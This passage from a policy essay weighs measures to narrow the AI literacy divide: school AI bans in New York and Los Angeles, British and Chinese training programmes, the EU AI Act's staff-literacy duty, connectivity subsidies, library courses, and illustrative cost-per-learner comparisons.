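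Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of better-off pupils and 30% of poorer ones learn to use AI well at home. If half of the remaining pupils in each group learned through school lessons, the shares would rise to 80% and 65%, and the gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 15. If a ban stopped those lessons, the gap would stay at 30 points.

The first part of the argument has some support, since RAND's survey found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to use it. The second part, that schools would otherwise have taught AI well, is more doubtful. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes two randomized trials in which 40% to 47% of pupils never used the AI platform they were offered. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week, or between one and three hours over a 36-week school year, so taking the tool away can't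 do much to widen a gap.

New York City officials argue that AI does young children more harm than good. In the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani compares AI to a kitchen stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use but a sixteen-year-old can learn to handle. Schools chancellor Kamar Samuels argues that children learn by struggling with hard problems, and that AI can remove that struggle. Mamdani also says he has not yet seen a study showing benefits for elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit.

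The evidence partly supports him. The trials in Nigeria and Taiwan that found gains involved older students, and Turkish high school students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam. If unsupervised AI use harms learning, better-off children who use it at home may be the ones it harms. But hints written by teachers largely prevented the harm in Türkiye, which suggests that schools could offer better tools than pupils find at home. American pupils also learned more when AI advised their human tutors. New York's rules allow that kind of tool because staff may use AI.

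New York's ban probably won't widen gaps much within a year, since the children it covers still have high school ahead of them. The Los Angeles ban is riskier for equality because a seventeen-year-old with no computer at home could leave school in 2027 and start looking for a job without any supervised practice with AI. The district could reduce that risk by teaching final-year pupils to question AI answers on paper.

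Neither district can remove AI completely. In Klein (2026), *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, the Stanford education professor Victor Lee points out that companies have built generative AI into search engines, translation tools and presentation software. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries above Google's search results, but pupils can hardly avoid reading them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try to restrict AI because it is everywhere. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products.

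Britain is trying nearly the opposite with disadvantaged pupils. In April 2026 the government invited companies to test AI tutoring tools in up to 1,000 schools, according to Policy Connect's *AI, Numeracy and Social Mobility* (2026). It has set aside £23 million to expand the tests, and successful tools could eventually reach 450,000 pupils on free school meals. Other governments could learn a lot from both the British and New York policies if someone compares the affected pupils with similar pupils elsewhere. New York can't make that comparison among its own younger pupils because its moratorium covers every child in the affected grades.

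### Courses for adults

Adults who have left school need to know what is worth learning and where to learn it. The US Department of Labor's voluntary framework helps with what to learn by giving colleges, employers and local workforce boards a common list of topics. Howell notes that the framework also has seven principles for delivering courses, including learning by doing and combining AI with human skills such as judgement. The list doesn't help people who have no college or employer nearby that offers a course.

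The US National Science Foundation launched AI-Ready America in March 2026. *精准施策，弥合人工智能素养鸿沟* ("Targeted measures to bridge the AI literacy gap") (Yan and Hu, 2026) describes the program as a national system for spreading AI from research into wider use. How much it helps underserved adults will depend largely on whether it pays for local teaching or mainly for materials that confident people can already find.

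The British government has set a much clearer target, promising free AI training to 10 million workers by 2030. Policy Connect reports that the government's industry partners have delivered a million courses. If each course went to a different person, that is a tenth of the target. A separate £187 million programme, announced in June 2025, is meant to bring AI learning to classrooms and communities and reach a million secondary school pupils.

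A target for the number of courses taken encourages programmes to recruit the people who are easiest to enrol. An office manager who takes three short courses adds three to the total, while a cleaner who needs a month of help with a computer adds one at most. The government could fix this cheaply by publishing how many learners had no degree, or had never used a chatbot, and how many could do a practical task after the course. A mass programme may still be worthwhile for people who only need a short introduction.

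Skills England, a government body, found several obstacles that free courses don't remove, including weak basic digital skills and confusion about what "AI skills" means. Policy Connect adds weak numeracy to the list. For example, someone with a feel for numbers will notice the mistake if a chatbot calculates that 15% off an £80 coat saves £20 instead of £12. The people Policy Connect interviewed worried that some people with weak numeracy accept any answer AI gives them, while others avoid AI altogether. The link to numeracy is a plausible theory rather than a measured effect, because it rests on interviews in a project launched by members of a numeracy council.

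China's work plan for 2026, issued by four government bodies in May, for the first time lists AI literacy as one of its six areas. Yan and Hu, who work at a Chinese research institute for public understanding of science, say this area has three tasks: using AI in education, training AI specialists and spreading everyday use. By December 2025, China had 602 million users of generative AI, 42.8% of the population. Yet in a national survey of people aged 18 to 69, only 12.5% said they understood AI fairly well or very well.

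The same survey suggests that one national course would suit few people. Among rural residents, 22.0% said they did not understand AI at all, compared with 8.3% of urban residents. Among people over 60, the figure was 33.2%. Yet older people were more likely than young people to agree strongly that AI is a good thing (34.2% against 19.9%). Yan and Hu therefore want older people to practise spotting faked faces and voices, rural residents to learn simple uses in farming, and industrial workers to practise with the smart machinery they use on the job. The essay gives no budget for these proposals.

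### Duties on employers

Employers can remove two obstacles by giving staff time to learn about AI and permission to use what they learn. Article 4 of the 2024 *EU AI Act* required organisations that develop or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

The European Commission then tried to drop the AI literacy duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. The Commission wanted member states to encourage literacy instead, but Parliament resisted, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). Parliament adopted a compromise on 16 June 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July.

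| Version of Article 4 | What it asks of an organisation |
|---|---|
| Original law, 2024 | Take measures to ensure, to its best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff |
| Commission's proposal | Nothing binding |
| Law since July 2026 | Take measures to support staff in developing AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level |

The law firm A&O Shearman calls the result "a binding obligation of means" in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which means that an employer has to make an effort but doesn't have to succeed. According to *AI literacy*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the duty applies to organisations of any size, including those whose staff only use a general chatbot, and extends to contractors who use AI on their behalf. Organisations don't need certificates, a standard course or an AI officer. The regulator advises them to keep records,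 because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone comes to harm.

A company could meet a loosely worded training duty by emailing everyone a slideshow and keeping a record of it. The Danish survey gives some reason for concern, since training without encouragement was associated with smaller reported benefits. But a stricter law might not do better. If it required every worker to pass a test, employers would probably buy the cheapest multiple-choice quiz, and knowledge tests are only modest evidence of useful skill. The looser duty at least lets employers fit training to the work, so a hospital can teach nurses about errors in patient summaries and a small shop can teach what its own staff need.

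A more serious weakness for equality is that Article 4 helps only people who operate or use AI in their work. If software sets a warehouse worker's shifts, the manager who runs the software should get training, but the worker may get none. Article 4 doesn't cover people without a job. In its negotiating position, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, Parliament had also wanted the Commission and member states to support AI literacy in the wider population. The final Article 4 calls for them to support organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones.

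### Devices, connections and subscriptions

AI literacy courses don't help people who can't get online. In 2021 Congress passed the Digital Equity Act, which provided $2.75 billion to help groups such as low earners, older people and rural residents get online and learn digital skills. In May 2025 President Trump called the act unconstitutional, and his administration cancelled its grants. Oduro and Akanegbu, writing for the research institute Data & Society, criticise the administration for promoting AI skills while ending funding to close the digital divide and cutting support for childcare.

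Another federal scheme, the Affordable Connectivity Program, took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of about 23 million households until its money ran out in 2024. Giving that many households the full discount would cost roughly $8 billion a year. Some of them would have paid for a connection anyway, so the cost per newly connected household is much higher than the full discount of $360 a year. But a discount can also keep a family from dropping its connection when money is short, and that benefit isn't included in a count of new connections.

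For AI, broadband subsidies are more a fallback than a main policy. Ford and Ford found that AI use barely varied among American households with incomes below $50,000, and free computers did little for children's schoolwork in Romania and California. Adults who have only a phone may still need a computer for tasks such as analysing data or formatting a job application, and many courses assume they have one.

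A newer idea is to subsidize AI itself. Malta and Singapore have announced schemes that give people who take an AI course free access to a paid AI tool for a limited period. At the common price of $20 a month, six months would cost $120 a person, though a government buying in bulk could pay less. Tying access to a course gives people a reason to enrol and makes it more likely that they will know how to use the tool.

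Requiring people to finish a course before they get a subscription may also keep the tool from those who would gain most. In the earlier example, where the two groups catch different shares of an AI's mistakes, raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 95% improves the less educated group's results by 10.5 points and the more educated group's by only 6. People who catch fewer mistakes gain more from the better model, but they are probably less likely to finish a course. The real difference between free and paid versions may be much smaller than in this example, and the government would eventually have to end the subsidy or keep paying for it. A government could test the requirement by offering some people the subscription immediately and others only after the course.

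### Local help, childcare and paid time

Libraries, adult education centres and charities can reach people who would never look for an AI course. Some employ digital navigators, who help people one to one with internet connections, devices and basic skills. If someone brings in a letter about a rent increase, a navigator can show them how to ask a chatbot about it, mention that the rules depend on the city, and check the answer with them. The learner gets the letter dealt with, so the lesson is useful even if they never use a chatbot again.

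This kind of teaching is slow, and a library needs enough staff to provide it. It also doesn't reach people who can't attend. In Akanegbu's research among Black workers and community leaders in Atlanta, office workers could often take courses during paid hours, while manual workers had to give up paid work to attend free training. One organisation ran its computing courses from about nine to five on weekdays, which ruled out many people with full-time jobs in shops, warehouses and fast food. Someone on $15 an hour who gave up 40 hours a week for six weeks would lose $3,600 in wages.

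Oduro and Akanegbu want governments to fund childcare, transport and paid training places. They point to DataWorks at the Georgia Institute of Technology as a model. It hires adults from marginalized communities for a year. The trainees learn tools such as Excel and the programming language Python while doing data projects for outside organisations, and they get a wage and health insurance.

Paying each learner a year's salary is expensive, so only a few people can receive one. But a course that is cheap to run can still cost learners a lot and lead to no job, or only to the insecure work that Akanegbu found in Atlanta. Her study covered one city, so it can't show how common this is or whether the same people would have done better without the course. Her findings are still a good reason to find out what happens to learners after a programme instead of counting certificates.

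Oduro and Akanegbu propose that governments fund AI courses only where there are verified routes to stable jobs with decent wages. They also want results broken down by race, class, gender, ability and neighbourhood. This breakdown matters because training providers that need good job figures have a reason to pick applicants who would have found work anyway. But tying all funding to jobs would be a mistake, because training can also help people who aren't looking for work, such as a retired person who learns to recognise a faked phone call.

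### Better products and languages

If a chatbot works badly in someone's language, improving the chatbot is more useful than teaching that person to write better prompts. Bulgaria, for example, has BgGPT, a model built for Bulgarian. According to the World Bank, a government AI assistant for teachers in Türkiye includes translation support meant to help over a million school-age Syrian refugees.

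Building a national model makes less sense if the largest companies' models soon become better at the same language. But those companies have less reason to work on a language with few paying customers, and a government may want a model it controls. A cheaper option is to collect good text and tests in a neglected language and share them with every developer, which would help whichever model people use.

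Simpler product design can also replace some teaching. In the course for educators that Xiao and colleagues studied, people mostly followed the template and often ignored techniques it left out. If a chatbot asks which city a tenant lives in before answering a question about rent, the tenant doesn't need to know that the city matters. An app that reads answers aloud could help people who read slowly. These changes reach everyone who uses the product, including people who never take a course.

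But an app can't prompt users for everything, and they still have to choose among its suggestions, as the Kenyan business owners did. Simplicity can also make a product seem more trustworthy than it is. A good design would show where an answer came from and flag when the answer is uncertain, even if that makes the product look less impressive.

### Universal or targeted provision

Lima do Nascimento (2026), in *Every student needs a minimum AI requirement*, argues that if universities make AI literacy an optional workshop, the students who attend will be those who already have the most support. He cites a British survey in which 95% of undergraduates used AI but only 48% felt that teaching staff were helping them develop the AI skills they would need at work. He proposes a minimum entitlement for every student in the first term, including free access to any tool that a course requires and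 practice in checking answers in the student's own subject.

For adults, the choice between universal and targeted teaching depends on what a government wants to achieve. A useful measure is the cost per additional competent user:

cost per additional competent user = total cost / people who become competent because of the course

"Competent" here means able to use a chatbot for an everyday task and catch a serious mistake. People who could already do this, or would soon have learned anyway, are not included in the count. The figures in the table are invented, and each column assumes 1,000 places.

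| | Compulsory school lesson | Optional online course | Library course | Library course with childcare and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $15,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| People who finish | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 900 |
| Additional competent users | 50 | 30 | 280 | 360 |
| Of these, from underserved groups | 25 | 6 | 280 | 360 |
| Cost per additional competent user | $300 | $667 | $1,071 | $1,944 |
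| Cost per additional competent user from an underserved group | $600 | $3,333 | $1,071 | $1,944 |

The online course is better than the library course for producing as many competent users as possible. To narrow the divide, the library course is the better choice because it costs about a third as much for each underserved person it helps. Most people who benefit from the online course were not underserved. The compulsory lesson helps only one pupil in twenty, but because pupils can't opt out, it costs the least per person helped, both overall and among the underserved. The only equivalent for adults is training that an employer requires.

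The case for the library course is fairly robust to its assumptions. The course would cost more per underserved person than the online course only if it produced fewer than 90 additional competent users, instead of 280. That could happen, because trials of AI teaching have had mixed results, and a slow, personal course doesn't necessarily work just because it seems more thorough.

Childcare and pay look less attractive in this example. They add $400,000 to the cost and produce 80 more competent users, at $5,000 each. Spending the same money on the basic library course would add 1,333 places and produce about 373 more competent users. That comparison holds only while enough people can attend without support. Once those people have all taken the course, the choice is between paying more and leaving out parents of small children and people who can't afford to miss a shift.

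Targeting has drawbacks not shown in the table. Staff have to check who is eligible, some people stay away from a course labelled as being for the disadvantaged, and people who earn slightly too much to qualify may need help just as badly. A library can avoid most of these problems by opening the course to anyone but advertising it in food banks, housing offices and job centres. For similar reasons, it makes sense for schools to require a lesson for all pupils and give extra practice to those who struggle.

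### Skills that go out of date

Companies change their models so often that a course may teach people to use a product that no longer exists. The sooner a skill becomes outdated, the more each year of competence costs. If the library course costs $1,071 for each additional competent user, a year of competence costs $214 when the skill lasts five years and $536 when it lasts two.

Courses should focus on judging AI answers, a skill that will stay useful longer than tricks for wording prompts. Those tricks date quickly because companies keep making models better at understanding plain requests. Lima do Nascimento wants students to be able to explain why they accepted, rejected or changed an answer, and to spot a false citation. One Policy Connect interviewee compared this with calculators, whose users still need to know whether an answer is in the right range. Checking will also change as AI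 agents do longer pieces of work, so people will need somewhere to return with new questions. A library that is open all year can meet that need better than a one-off campaign.

### People who decline AI for good reasons

Some people choose not to use AI because they don't want it to have their personal data, they enjoy doing the task themselves, or they have looked at a chatbot and found nothing they need. If a policy's success is measured by the number of users, all of these people count as failures. China's State Council, for instance, wants new devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 90% of people by 2030. Yan and Hu argue that such a target also depends on whether citizens can use the technology and judge its risks, but someone who understands AI well and declines to use it would still count against the target.

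The school framework takes a better approach by including deciding not to use AI among the skills pupils should learn. A course for adults could do the same, and measure whether people can explain their choice rather than how often they log in. That would also guard against the opposite error of officials accepting "not interested" from someone who has never seen a chatbot do anything useful.

People can freely refuse to use AI only if refusing causes them little difficulty. Pensioners who have to use a chatbot to query a tax bill have no real choice, whatever they learned in an AI literacy course. Public offices therefore need to keep a telephone line or a counter open for people who decline to use AI, as well as for those who can't use it.

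### Whether literacy campaigns let companies off

Howell argues that the risks come from inappropriate use, not from the AI tools themselves, and that education addresses them better than regulation. Her examples include a consulting report with invented citations and a legal brief based on fictitious cases. Someone should have checked both documents, but the tools produced the false references, and their makers can do much more than individual users to reduce how often that happens.

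In the same example, where the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the less educated group catches half as many mistakes as the more educated group, and its final answers are 6 points less accurate. A course that raised the share of mistakes the less educated group catches from 30% to 45% would cut the gap to 3 points. If the company instead raised the chatbot's accuracy to 90%, the gap would also fall to 3 points, but both groups would benefit, including people who never enrolled in the course.

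Oduro and Akanegbu say that technology companies often use talk of AI literacy as a "political smokescreen" for their investments. They also found that many public-private courses teach a particular company's product but are presented as teaching general skills. Britain's free courses come through industry partners, so the risk applies there too. Companies can reasonably answer that they know their tools best and can pay for courses on a scale that governments have not matched. A government that accepts company-funded courses could still have someone independent choose the content and test what people learn, including whether they know the product's weaknesses.

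Some duties on companies reduce how much people need to know about AI. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Lewis Silkin. Rules on marking AI-generated content also apply, and A&O Shearman gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were already on the market. Labels don't show whether an answer is correct, and criminals who fake a relative's voice won't add them. But clear labels can help protect people who have never heard of deepfakes and haven't taken a course.

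AI literacy also gives people little power over decisions that an employer or company makes about them. A worker may understand exactly how an automated system cut their shifts and still have no way to challenge it. Oduro and Akanegbu conclude that training can't replace protections such as a living wage, paid sick leave and the right to form a union. Unions on local training boards could link training to worker protection by helping workers get courses before they lose their jobs and wages.
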